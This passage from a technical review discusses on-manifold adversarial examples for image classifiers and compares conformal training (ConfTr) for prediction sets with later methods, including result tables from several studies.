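The MNIST results also complicate the idea that on-manifold examples are just generalization errors. A normally trained network correctly classified 98.8% of clean test images but only 10.7% of images from the latent attack. If the attacked images kept their true labels, the 1.2% test error is a poor guide to how many mistakes an attacker can find on the manifold. If many changed class, the attack was partly invalid. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their latent attack can move an image far in pixel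 space, so its success rates are not directly comparable with those of the pixel attack.

Xiao and colleagues therefore tried a second attack with a fixed limit on the size of the pixel change. It can move an image only in the directions in which the training images of its class vary most, or only in those in which they vary least. The attack reduced a normal CIFAR10 network's accuracy to 12% with the 500 directions of greatest variation and to 22% with the 500 of least variation. They conclude that on-manifold attacks are stronger. They say the same of an adversarially trained network, but the text reports lower accuracy for the directions of least variation (58.7% against 66.4%), so it probably has the two figures swapped.

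Five hundred directions are a very loose approximation to the manifold, though. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimate in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the natural images of a CIFAR10 class have only about 20 dimensions. The manifold may curve through many more than 20 directions, but most points in the 500-dimensional space will still be off it.

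Xiao and colleagues explain the split between the two kinds of robustness with a simple model in which each class follows a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions. If the data have no variation at all in some directions, even a tiny change in those directions is infinitely surprising to the model, so a pixel attack concentrates there. Adversarial training responds by widening the model's distribution, mostly where the data vary least. The size of the effect depends on the true variance λ in a direction and on a penalty L on large changes:

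$$\frac{\lambda_{\text{trained}}}{\lambda}=\frac12+\frac{1}{L\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac14+\frac{1}{L\lambda}}$$

With L = 10, a variance of 1 grows by about 19%, while a variance of 0.01 grows nearly 14-fold. On-manifold training instead widens the directions in which the data vary most. Each kind of training therefore prepares the classifier for changes that the other kind of attack rarely makes. The model is linear and fits a distribution rather than training a neural network, but Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern in adversarial examples on MNIST and CIFAR10.

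According to Xiao and colleagues, Lin's group used on-manifold examples to fool classifiers, Patel and colleagues (2021) used them to improve the calibration of confidence estimates, and Kwon and Lee (2021) used them to improve model compression.

### Other explanations for the trade-off

Some later theory supports the idea that accuracy and robustness can vary separately. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) study small two-layer networks on data with fewer dimensions than the space around them. They prove that a larger gap between these dimensions does not affect accuracy on natural data but makes a normally trained network more vulnerable off the manifold.

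Removing the surplus dimensions does not make networks robust in practice, although by that account it should help. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, credit Stutz's paper with introducing the distinction between on- and off-manifold examples, and propose that slow training is part of the problem. They illustrate this with a classifier that separates birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but a large insect can have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak distinguishes the two even then, but it varies much less. Gradient descent learns quickly from features with high variance and slowly from those with low variance, so training usually stops before the classifier makes full use of the beak.

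In one of their experiments on artificial data, accuracy reached 100% within 100 passes through the training set, but the boundary between the classes kept moving farther from the data long afterwards. Training for longer and using optimization methods that correct for differences in variance made normally trained networks much more robust. Robustness improved here without a loss of accuracy, but this does not show that the same is possible for the strongest attacks on large photographs.

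In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how far 100 CIFAR10 test images were from the nearest points where a network's prediction changes. The training method affected this distance much more than the network's test accuracy did. This fits the 2019 finding for fixed models, but it doesn't show whether a training method can increase the distance without reducing accuracy.

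Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) give a different reason for the loss of accuracy. They show that, in a linear model where a perfectly accurate and robust solution exists, training on correctly labelled perturbed examples can still increase ordinary error when data are limited. Extra unlabelled data can remove this increase. This agrees with Stutz's result that adversarial training on Fonts matched the accuracy of normal training when it had more data. Observing a trade-off therefore does not prove that it is unavoidable.

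Salvatore and colleagues cite on-manifold examples as a reason why leaving the manifold "can't be the full explanation" of adversarial vulnerability. They look instead at the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. For a normal CIFAR10 network, this set extends through about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, so almost any image is close to one that the network would confidently classify as a cat. Among the 18 networks they compared, the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions. Even the best network's set had about 250, compared with about 10 for natural images by the same measure. This is a correlation, and fewer dimensions could be a result of robust training rather than the reason it works.

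In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended the off-manifold account to models that link images with text. They found that attacks push the model's internal representation of an image away from those of clean images, and they use this distance to detect attacks. Stutz's pixel-space measurements could not be used for detection because, on datasets whose manifold had to be learned, they required the clean original for comparison.

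Stutz and his co-authors expected on-manifold training to become more useful as generative models improved. Attackers now use these better models. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), for example, describes changing the latent code of a pretrained diffusion model, the type behind many current image generators. According to Salvatore and colleagues, the leading defences instead use diffusion models to generate extra images, then apply ordinary adversarial training in pixel space. Of the CIFAR10 networks whose accuracy they report, the most robust reaches 71% against L∞ changes of up to 8/255.

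## Conformal training as a method and as a baseline

An ordinary classifier learns by minimizing cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability it gives the true label. The size of its prediction sets depends on how many wrong labels score above the conformal threshold, and the hardest calibration examples set that threshold. At 99% coverage, all but about 1% of true labels must pass, so a few difficult images can lower the threshold and add labels to the sets for many easy ones, which cross-entropy training does not specifically prevent.

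Others had worked on this problem before Stutz and his co-authors. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (Correia, Massoli and colleagues, 2024) credits the idea of conformal training to Nicolo Colombo and Vladimir Vovk's *Training conformal predictors* (2020) and to a 2021 paper by Anthony Bellotti. *Conformal Risk Minimization with Variance Reduction* (Noorani, Romero and colleagues, 2024) instead classes Colombo and Vovk's paper with methods that adjust a few parameters of an already trained model.

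Bellotti's method works on logits, the raw outputs that a network converts into probabilities. During training, its sets contain every label with a logit above 1. The loss penalizes large sets and any gap between a batch's coverage and the target. The value 1 is arbitrary because the network can shift all its logits to match. But the threshold used after training comes from calibration and depends on the network, and Bellotti's training does not account for this dependence. ConfTr adds calibration to every training step and also allows losses that depend on which labels the sets contain.

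### How the training works

Each step splits a batch of labelled examples in half. The algorithm scores the true labels in the first half and takes a low quantile of those scores as the threshold τ, using a smooth version of sorting so that gradients can pass through it. It then builds "soft" sets for the second half, in which label k belongs to the set for input x to the degree

$$C_k(x)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{E_k(x)-\tau}{T}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

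E_k(x) is the label's score, and the temperature T controls how gradually membership changes around the threshold. The sum of the memberships is the soft size of the set, and the penalty is usually the amount by which it exceeds one:

$$\Omega(x)=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k C_k(x)-1\Big)$$

Suppose a network gives three labels probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, with a threshold of 0.20 and a temperature of 0.1. The memberships are about 0.99, 0.62 and 0.18, so the soft size is 1.80, compared with an actual set size of 2, and the penalty is 0.80. A temperature of 0.01 would give a more accurate soft size of 1.99, but the third label's gradient would be too small to affect training much.

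Lowering all its scores would also lower the threshold, so the network has to separate true labels from wrong ones to reduce the penalty. ConfTr can therefore work with a size penalty alone, while Bellotti's method, which fixes the threshold, needs a second term to stop the network from producing empty sets.

Stutz and his co-authors used the logarithms of the probabilities as scores during training. Training on the probabilities themselves was unstable, a problem they attribute to weak gradients.

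An optional classification loss gives control over the contents of the sets:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(x,y)=L_{y,y}\,\big(1-C_y(x)\big)+\sum_{k\ne y}L_{y,k}\,C_k(x)$$

The first term penalizes leaving out the true label y. The second term penalizes including particular wrong labels, with weights L that the user chooses. If the true label is the second one in the example, and L is 1 for that label and 0 elsewhere, the loss is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38.

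After training, the user discards the soft sets and batch thresholds and runs ordinary conformal prediction on held-out examples, so the approximations made in training cannot break the coverage guarantee.

### The original results

*Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers* reports results at 99% coverage, averaged over ten trained networks with ten random calibration/test splits each. It uses both the threshold method described earlier and adaptive prediction sets (APS), which add labels from the most to the least probable until their total probability reaches a calibrated level. The table shows the average number of labels per set. "ConfTr+" is ConfTr with the classification loss, used here only to keep the true label in the set.

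| Data | Ordinary, threshold | Bellotti, threshold | ConfTr, threshold | ConfTr+, threshold | Ordinary, APS | ConfTr+, APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.23 | 2.70 | 2.18 | 2.11 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.05 | 1.90 | 1.69 | 1.67 | 2.36 | 1.72 |
| EMNIST | 2.66 | 3.48 | 2.66 | 2.49 | 4.23 | 2.87 |
| CIFAR10 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 2.84 | 3.30 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR100 | 10.63 | 10.91 | 10.78 | 10.44 | 16.62 | 12.73 |

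With the classification loss, ConfTr made threshold sets 2% to 19% smaller and APS sets 11% to 32% smaller. The paper describes these reductions as consistent, but with the size penalty alone, ConfTr only matched ordinary training on EMNIST and did slightly worse on CIFAR100 (a version of CIFAR10 with 100 classes).

On EMNIST, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, the threshold method with an ordinary network gave sets at least as small as APS with ConfTr. ConfTr's gains with APS are therefore less useful than they look, since someone who only wants small sets could switch to the threshold method without retraining. APS, however, is meant to make coverage more even across inputs.

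Calibrating during training clearly helped on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. A variant that used a fixed threshold instead produced sets averaging 2.50 labels on MNIST and 2.69 on Fashion-MNIST, both well above ConfTr's averages. On CIFAR10, the variant matched ConfTr at 2.84. The CIFAR experiments retrained only the last layer of a network already trained with cross-entropy, which the paper suggests left little room for improvement.

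ConfTr can also change which labels appear together. On CIFAR10, penalizing "cat" in the sets for other classes lowered the share of those sets containing it from 36.5% to 26.4%, while the average set grew only from 2.84 to 2.92 labels. On CIFAR100, penalizing natural things in the sets for human-made ones reduced such overlaps from 40.1% to 15.8%, but the average set grew much more, from 10.4 to 16.5 labels. The coverage guarantee doesn't apply to these properties, so users have to check them on test data.

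### Noisy thresholds and gradients

A batch of 100 leaves only 50 examples for calibration, too few to guarantee 99% coverage even with the lowest score as the threshold. With batches of this size, ConfTr failed on MNIST, producing sets of 7 to 10 labels and accuracies between 11% and 23%. Batches of 500 gave sets averaging 2.18 labels. Small batches do not always fail, though, since Stutz and his coauthors' own search selected batches of 100 for Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST.

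Noorani and colleagues found a form of noise that larger batches do not remove. If 250 examples calibrate the threshold, it lies at about the second- or third-lowest score. With 2,500, it is about the 25th-lowest, which varies much less from batch to batch. In both cases, however, the threshold's gradient comes from the one example that happens to occupy that position. They prove that the correct gradient is an average over all examples whose true-label score lies exactly at the threshold:

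$$\frac{\partial\tau}{\partial w}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial E_y(x)}{\partial w}\;\middle|\;E_y(x)=\tau\right]$$

Their variance-reduced method approximates this by averaging the gradients of the few examples nearest the threshold. Using more examples reduces the noise but adds bias, because some of them lie further away. The proof assumes that smooth sorting returns the exact quantile. Heavier smoothing would blend several neighbouring examples, so ConfTr may already do some of this averaging in practice. Even so, the new method cut the standard deviation of set size across MNIST runs from 0.73 to 0.35.

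Noise in the threshold also causes a bias, because set size is a curved function of the threshold and its average over noisy thresholds differs from its value at the average threshold. In *Direct Prediction Set Minimization via Bilevel Conformal Classifier Training*, Shi, Shahrokhi and colleagues (2025) prove under some assumptions that ConfTr's error in estimating its objective shrinks no faster than 1/s for batch size s. Their own method's error is at most about 1/√n for n training examples. These rates leave out constants, so a user can't work out from them how much smaller the sets will be.

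Their bilevel method keeps one threshold throughout training and adjusts it slightly with each batch. For a target of 90% coverage, a true label outside its prediction set loosens the threshold by 0.9 of a step, and one inside tightens it by 0.1, so the adjustments cancel out when a tenth of the true labels are outside. On CIFAR100, this threshold was less accurate than ConfTr's batch thresholds for the first 25 passes through the data, but its error was close to zero after 35.

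Bat-Sheva Einbinder and colleagues (2022) also use scores from small batches, but to reduce overconfidence and make coverage more even. As Shi and colleagues describe it, their method penalizes the difference between the score distribution and a uniform one. In Shi's experiments it gave smaller sets than ConfTr in 10 of 12 comparisons, although it was not designed mainly to produce small sets.

### Accuracy and the learning signal

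ConfTr's size penalty does not reward ranking the true label first. On EMNIST, training with this penalty alone lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 77.1% without changing the average set size. On a two-class wine-quality dataset, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 73.8% while the sets shrank only from 1.76 labels to 1.75.

In *C-Adapter*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue that losing accuracy eventually makes the sets larger. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR100 and ImageNet with increasing weight on the size penalty. Accuracy fell steadily, and at every weight the threshold sets were larger than with ordinary training. APS sets on CIFAR100 shrank at first and then grew.

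Their alternative leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a small layer, or adapter, that can change the classifier's scores but not their order. The adapter learns to make true labels score better than randomly chosen ones, which reduces set size across all coverage levels at once. On ImageNet, at 90% coverage, it reduced one network's APS sets from 9.21 labels to 2.86 but its threshold sets only from 2.42 to 2.34, so most of the gain again came from using APS.

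Liu's results also suggest that a loss of accuracy is not the whole explanation. When Liu and colleagues trained the adapter with ConfTr's size loss, the order of the labels was fixed, so accuracy could not fall. At 99% coverage, the level used in training, threshold sets still grew from 33.8 labels to 43.2, while the adapter's own loss reduced them to 30.3. If they split their batches of 256 as ConfTr does, the threshold was close to the lowest of just 128 scores, so noise in the threshold is a more likely cause.

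ConfTr also has difficulty training a deep network from random weights. When Correia and colleagues tried this on CIFAR10, the version with only a size penalty had 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, and its sets contained 9.9 of the ten labels on average. Adding the classification loss raised accuracy to 86% and reduced the average set size to 2.16 labels, still more than the 1.69 from ordinary training.

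Their theory helps to explain this. It concerns the conditional entropy H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known. They prove that the average set size gives an upper limit on it:

$$H(Y|X)\le \text{constant}+\left(1-\alpha+\tfrac{1}{n+1}\right)\log \mathbb{E}\,|C(X)|$$

ConfTr therefore lowers an upper bound on this uncertainty. But cross-entropy is also an upper bound on it, and gives the network direct information about the true label of every example. Correia and colleagues use several tighter bounds as training losses. One of them, the DPI bound, adjusts cross-entropy for how much probability the network places inside its own prediction sets, and is provably tighter than cross-entropy. Another uses only set sizes, as ConfTr does, and it too did badly on CIFAR100, with sets of 40.3 labels compared with 19.7 for ordinary training. This supports their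 explanation that set size alone is too weak a signal for training a large network from scratch.

### Errors in the soft size

Jia, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Training with Provably Controllable Learning Bounds*, found that ConfTr's soft sizes on CIFAR100 stayed far above the true sizes throughout training. The earlier example shows how this can happen if we add 97 more labels, each with a probability close to zero. None of them enters the actual set, but each has a soft membership of about 0.12, so together they add about 11.6 to the soft size. They also supply about 96% of the gradient with respect to the threshold.

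This example uses plain probabilities. With log-probabilities and a temperature of 1, a label with a probability of 0.0001 would have a membership of 0.0005, so ConfTr's original version should be less affected when most labels are far below the threshold. A gap between the soft and true sizes is also not harmful in itself, since training depends on the slope of the loss, not its level.

Jia and colleagues avoid soft sets by multiplying each example's cross-entropy by the rank of its true label. If the true label in the earlier example is the one with probability 0.25, its rank is 2 and its loss counts double. They prove that the average rank bounds the expected set size from above, and report sets 21% smaller on average than those of other conformal training methods. Jia, Shi and Yan Yan also worked on the bilevel method, so the two papers are not independent tests of ConfTr.

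### Set sizes in the re-runs

The table compares the average sizes of threshold sets from three of these studies. The DPI rows come from Correia's group, the variance-reduced rows from Noorani's, and the bilevel rows from Shi's. Kuzushiji-MNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, OrganAMNIST contains abdominal CT scans, Caltech-101 contains photographs of objects, and iNaturalist contains photographs of plants and animals. DenseNet and ResNet are types of neural network for images.

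| New method | Data | Coverage | Ordinary training | ConfTr | New method's sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPI bound | MNIST | 99% | 2.29 | 6.28 | 2.24 |
| DPI bound | Fashion-MNIST | 99% | 2.39 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| DPI bound | EMNIST | 99% | 2.06 | 1.99 | 1.98 |
| DPI bound | CIFAR10 | 99% | 1.69 | 9.90 | 1.64 |
| DPI bound | CIFAR100 | 99% | 19.70 | 32.80 | 17.55 |
| Variance-reduced | MNIST | 99% | 4.12 | 3.99 | 3.69 |
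| Variance-reduced | Fashion-MNIST | 99% | 3.22 | 3.05 | 2.80 |
| Variance-reduced | Kuzushiji-MNIST | 99% | 4.98 | 4.76 | 4.66 |
| Variance-reduced | OrganAMNIST | 99% | 4.82 | 6.36 | 4.78 |
| Variance-reduced | CIFAR10 | 90% | 2.88 | 2.81 | 2.51 |
| Bilevel | Caltech-101, DenseNet | 90% | 3.50 | 4.10 | 0.90 |
| Bilevel | Caltech-101, ResNet | 90% | 1.57 | 1.52 | 0.91 |
| Bilevel | CIFAR100, DenseNet | 90% | 2.59 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
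| Bilevel | CIFAR100, ResNet | 90% | 3.39 | 3.77 | 2.94 |
| Bilevel | iNaturalist, DenseNet | 90% | 94.58 | 79.93 | 61.22 |
| Bilevel | iNaturalist, ResNet | 90% | 99.48 | 76.73 | 70.04 |

ConfTr beat ordinary training in 10 of these 16 comparisons and lost in 6. Its worst results came from Correia's group, and the one on MNIST is probably an accident of tuning. The threshold method gave sets averaging 6.28 labels with the settings the group's search selected for it, but 2.08 with those selected for APS. The smaller sets would have beaten both ordinary training and the DPI bound. The difference also shows how sensitive ConfTr is to its settings, since a systematic search could miss ones that made its sets a third of the size.

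On CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, Correia and colleagues tuned the batch size, learning rate and temperature, but took the target set size and loss weights from the original paper. Stutz and his co-authors had chosen these for retraining a last layer, not for training a whole network from scratch. ConfTr did much better when Correia's group split CIFAR100 across 500 simulated devices that kept their data private. When the classifier could also use the device's identity, ConfTr's sets averaged 41.2 labels, compared with 52.3 for ordinary training and 48.6 for the DPI bound.

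Noorani and colleagues gave ConfTr and their own method identical settings, and say that optimizing ConfTr was not their aim. The comparison is therefore a fair test of the gradient correction, but it doesn't show how the two methods compare when each is tuned. All their networks were also weak. Ordinary training on MNIST gave sets averaging 4.12 labels, compared with 2.23 in the original ConfTr paper for the same kind of linear model at the same coverage. On Kuzushiji-MNIST, the difference between ConfTr and their method is well within the variation between runs.

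Shi and colleagues appear to have trained ConfTr on plain probabilities, which the original paper had found unstable. Their headline result is that their sets are 20% smaller than the best competitor's, but this depends heavily on Caltech-101. Without that dataset, the average reduction across both ways of building sets is about 6%. An average of 0.90 labels means that at least a tenth of the sets were empty, which is of little use to someone who needs an answer. ConfTr's usual penalty does not reward shrinking a set below one label.

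Liu and colleagues put ConfTr at a different disadvantage in their direct comparison on CIFAR100 by training it for 99% coverage and testing it at 90%. ConfTr still improved APS sets, but not threshold sets.

The original results may in turn overstate ConfTr's benefit. Stutz and his co-authors tried up to 792 combinations of settings per dataset and chose the one that gave the smallest sets on random splits of the same calibration and test examples they used for the reported results. This selection could account for part of a small gain, such as the 3% on CIFAR10. Correia and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing settings only on training data, and ConfTr still reduced set size by 28% on Fashion-MNIST.
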